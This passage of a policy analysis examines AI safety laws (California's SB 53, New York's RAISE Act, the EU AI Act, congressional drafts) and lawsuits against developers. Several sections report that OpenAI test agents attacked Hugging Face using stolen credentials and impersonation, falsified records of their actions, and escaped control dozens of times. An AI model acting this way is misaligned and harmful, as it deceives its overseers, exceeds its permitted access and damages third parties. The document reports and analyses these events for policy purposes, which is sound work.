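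The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessors and the security of model weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could relax a safeguard and release a model weeks before explaining the change. SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and did not prevent the withdrawal.

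The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks these rules for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005 percent of a year's sales.

### How the bill shrank

SB 53 replaced a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind it hypothetical.

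Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then cut the second one further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table gives the most important ones.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
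| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Some types of incident | Count even without actual harm | Count only if they cause harm |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Changes to who is covered | The attorney general can make them | The legislature has to pass them |

The audits would have checked only whether companies followed their own safety plans, so even the earlier version let companies set the standards. Dropping the audits still matters, because without them the state mostly has to rely on what a company or its staff disclose.

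Industry did not get everything it wanted. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes, quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet. The groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. The law contains no such grace period.

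The same letter fits poorly with the theory that big companies use regulation to burden small competitors. The trade groups did object that the bill focused on large developers, and pointed out that a smaller company such as DeepSeek can build a risky model. That argument would have suited the large companies they represent, but it was also correct, and the governor's own expert group had made it. Legislators still kept the exemption for smaller companies.

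### The attack that did not count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

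Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". He was right about the first three categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth is less clear, because some of the agents falsified records of their actions during a test of hacking rather than deception. METR did not report this until more than two weeks after Snow spoke, and OpenAI could argue that the falsified records did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer must make that judgement itself before deciding whether to report, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

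Wiener, who has a reputation to defend, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's audits might at least have led someone to examine OpenAI's sandboxes beforehand, though auditors can miss flaws, as OpenAI's own staff did.

Even a report to the state would not have told the public much. CalMatters (2025) noted that nobody can obtain incident reports through a public records request, and that companies' trade secrets may be removed before legislators see the reports. There are good reasons to keep details of a security flaw private, but other developers learn nothing from a confidential report unless officials pass on the lesson, as NASA does with pilots' mistakes.

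The law's whistleblower protection covers more kinds of harm. An employee whose job involves managing these risks may warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger before any harm occurs. The final bill removed this protection for contractors, and other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 and a new office to oversee developers.

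The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. Companies that refuse to sign the voluntary Code of Practice must comply with the Act in some other way.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above 10^25 operations |
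| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Similar, with a state oversight office | Assess and reduce risks, secure models, report incidents to the European Commission |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
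| Enforcement | In force since January 2026 | Begins in January 2027 | The Act allows fines on these developers from August 2026 |

For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum penalty. The European rules also require developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. They may not cover an attack by a prototype like OpenAI's, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that developers put on the European market.

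All three drew heavily on what companies were already doing, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an early model. SB 53's opening findings describe published frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" but some developers' reports as inconsistent or insufficient. Europe also copied the form of the frameworks, but gave a regulator the power to decide whether the contents are good enough.

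### A good practice or a low standard

Turning an industry's habits into law can help careful companies by easing the collective-action problem, even if those companies don't have to change anything. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. It argued that without a law, companies with more powerful models would have a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

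But SB 53 only partly solves this problem. It requires a company to keep publishing a framework and forbids it to lie about whether it follows that framework, but the company can still lower the framework's standards to match a rival's. Under the European rules, a company that did this might have to persuade the Commission that its remaining safeguards were adequate.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new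 AI safety law*). It believed the model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this.

OpenAI also conceded that its wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, this ambiguity would have been an embarrassment at most. Now it could determine whether the company owes a fine, so the law did put some pressure on OpenAI. Unfortunately, the safest legal response for a company is to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

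Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The state expected to spend a few million dollars a year on receiving and reviewing reports, and perhaps a few hundred thousand on enforcement. That budget cannot pay for much independent checking of companies that spend billions on each new model.

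### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules, neither of which was written for AI. The case does not depend on the attack being a reportable incident under SB 53.

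The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on LessWrong, Bonta alleges under this law that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety and acted unfairly by building such capable models without matching safeguards. He also counts the agents' use of stolen credentials and impersonation as fraud by the company.

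A public nuisance interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as when a factory pollutes a town's river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. His argument is close to Soares's example of the neighbour with the lead dust, except that the state is asking a court to stop the testing as well as make the company pay.

Much of the dispute concerns what OpenAI has disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been open about the incident and worked constructively with Bonta's office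 (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. The injunction he is requesting probably matters more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53's own enforcement clause provides only for fines.

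Bonta could have brought claims under SB 53 if he thought OpenAI had broken its published framework or misled people about catastrophic risk. The older laws may have suited him better because they don't require him to prove that the danger met SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. SB 53 also states that its duties add to those under other laws. If large companies had fully controlled the drafting, they would probably have asked for compliance with SB 53 to protect them from suits like this one.

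Other plaintiffs have also sued AI companies. Florida had already sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* called it the first such case by a state. Texas and a group of eight other states followed. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives' own warnings of catastrophe and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

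These cases offer some support to people who would rather rely on existing law than pass new statutes, because an attorney general can sue without waiting for a legislature. But lawsuits are slow, and one LessWrong reader doubted that the California case would have any effect in time unless Bonta sought a preliminary injunction. A deception claim also works best against companies that made ambitious promises, so a developer that never promised to be careful would be harder to sue.

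### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered stronger measures than California's, though by early autumn it had passed no comprehensive AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A group of senators has been negotiating a separate bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

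| | Obernolte–Trahan draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| Audits | Federal auditing standards | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Senators disagreed about who should run the tests |
| Power over a dangerous model | Fines of up to $1 million a day | The commerce secretary can suspend it if catastrophe is imminent | The government can block its release, and the company can go to court |
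| Effect on the states | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | State attorneys general can choose to receive incident reports | Overrides state AI laws |
| Status | Released for comment on 4 June | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |

The daily fine in the June draft could reach $365 million over a year, which even a large company would find hard to ignore. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that the draft took much of the rest from California, including the $500 million threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Such broad opposition makes it unlikely that a single company wrote the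 draft, though it does not necessarily make the draft a fair compromise.

The Senate draft would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. This would fill the main gap in SB 53, which a company can satisfy by faithfully following a weak plan. The duty's effect would depend on what courts considered adequate care for a technology that even its developers don't fully understand.

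### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic has also proposed a bill of its own. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

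The first two choices would both help a developer. Without licensing, it would be harder to remove an evaluator that approved models too easily in order to keep its clients. If the government had to go to court first, the model would stay available while a judge considered the evidence. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the model immediately, and the company would have to sue. That difference of perhaps a few weeks could be decisive if the developer planned to publish the weights.

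The June shutdown of two Anthropic models also gives the company a respectable reason to want a judge involved. A possible compromise would let officials block a model for a few days on their own authority, then require a court's approval to continue. Still, a company should not decide how much evidence the government needs to stop that company's products.

### Companies on different sides

The leading companies have disagreed over these measures. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for changes, then concluded that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic later supported SB 53, while CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators changed it further. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the European Code, but Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act.

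Nvidia's interests differ because it sells chips to almost every developer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that separate rules in each state would halt the industry. He has also opposed limits on selling chips to China, which affect Nvidia's revenue more directly than safety reports do.

OpenAI has changed its position since the attack on Hugging Face and now wants California to strengthen SB 53. It may have learned from the incident, and it may also prefer clear rules for every developer to a series of lawsuits aimed mainly at itself. Either motive could lead to a better law, so legislators can accept OpenAI's help without knowing which is genuine.

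Political money has gone to both supporters and opponents of AI safety laws, with more going to opponents. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put $20 million into a committee for state races in California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

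Some of the money also goes directly to the legislators who write these laws. Mission Local reported that Wiener, who was running for Congress, had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. These donations don't prove that a legislator changed a bill in return. People also give to politicians who already agree with them, and Wiener had proposed SB 1047 over the objections of OpenAI's leaders. The larger sums could have more effect by frightening other legislators, who may decide that a safety bill is not worth an expensive campaign against them, and this effect would not be visible in a bill's amendments.

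### One national rule, or fifty states

Companies and safety groups disagree most sharply about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Cato Institute supports preemption. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato review of Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules. Londono calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

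This is a good argument in general. Developers release the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere cannot vote for its legislators. Filling out fifty different reporting forms would also take up safety staff's time without making anyone safer.

For catastrophic risk, however, the patchwork of state laws is still small. California and New York require much the same things of the same companies. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025) suggested that such coordination might help the two laws withstand attempts to preempt them. SB 53 stops Californian cities from adding their own rules. It also lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

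Safety groups fear that Congress would remove state protections and put little in their place. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups now suing the five developers, wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". In November 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general also opposed an earlier attempt at preemption, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

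The June draft was milder than these objections suggest. It would have overridden state laws on developing models, but not on using them, and only for three years. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. But three years is a long time in AI. If the draft had become law in June 2026, California could not have fixed SB 53's definition of an incident after the Hugging Face attack, and would have had to wait for Congress to act.

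Steinhauser's test seems the right one. It might be worth giving up some state laws for a federal law with licensed verifiers, a duty of care and a power to block dangerous models, which would protect people better than SB 53 does, but not for one that copied SB 53 and prevented states from improving on it. Anyone who distrusts regulators has another reason to be wary of preemption, because a company would then need to capture only one national agency.

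### Capture, weakness or too soon to tell

There is clear evidence that industry pressure weakened these laws, especially in California, where the legislature's analysts recorded the changes. The companies mostly won the freedom to set their own standards. But the laws do not closely resemble the captured regulation that Tabarrok and Kokotajlo described. SB 53 spares small companies most of its duties instead of driving them out of business, and neither it nor the RAISE Act requires a licence that could protect the leading developers from competition.

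Opponents of SB 1047 also had reasons besides profit. When they called the concerns behind it hypothetical in 2024, no AI system had done anything like the attack on Hugging Face, and Newsom could reasonably ask for expert advice before signing. Two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blames for the attack.

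Tabarrok also warned that safety laws would serve unrelated causes. SB 53 has one such provision, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it takes effect only if legislators fund it. His warning about the military has more support, since SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state has limited power over national defence, so these exceptions may have been unavoidable, but they mean the law does not cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

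SB 53 has done some good by making it risky for a company to misdescribe its own safeguards. Precautions that developers took because of the law are harder to find. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act for only four months. The record so far therefore supports the criticism that these laws are weak better than the criticism that industry captured them, and it is too short to show whether weak laws lead to stronger ones.

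From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report will cover a year in which OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If it lists few or no incidents, legislators will have a strong reason to restore the broader definition they removed.
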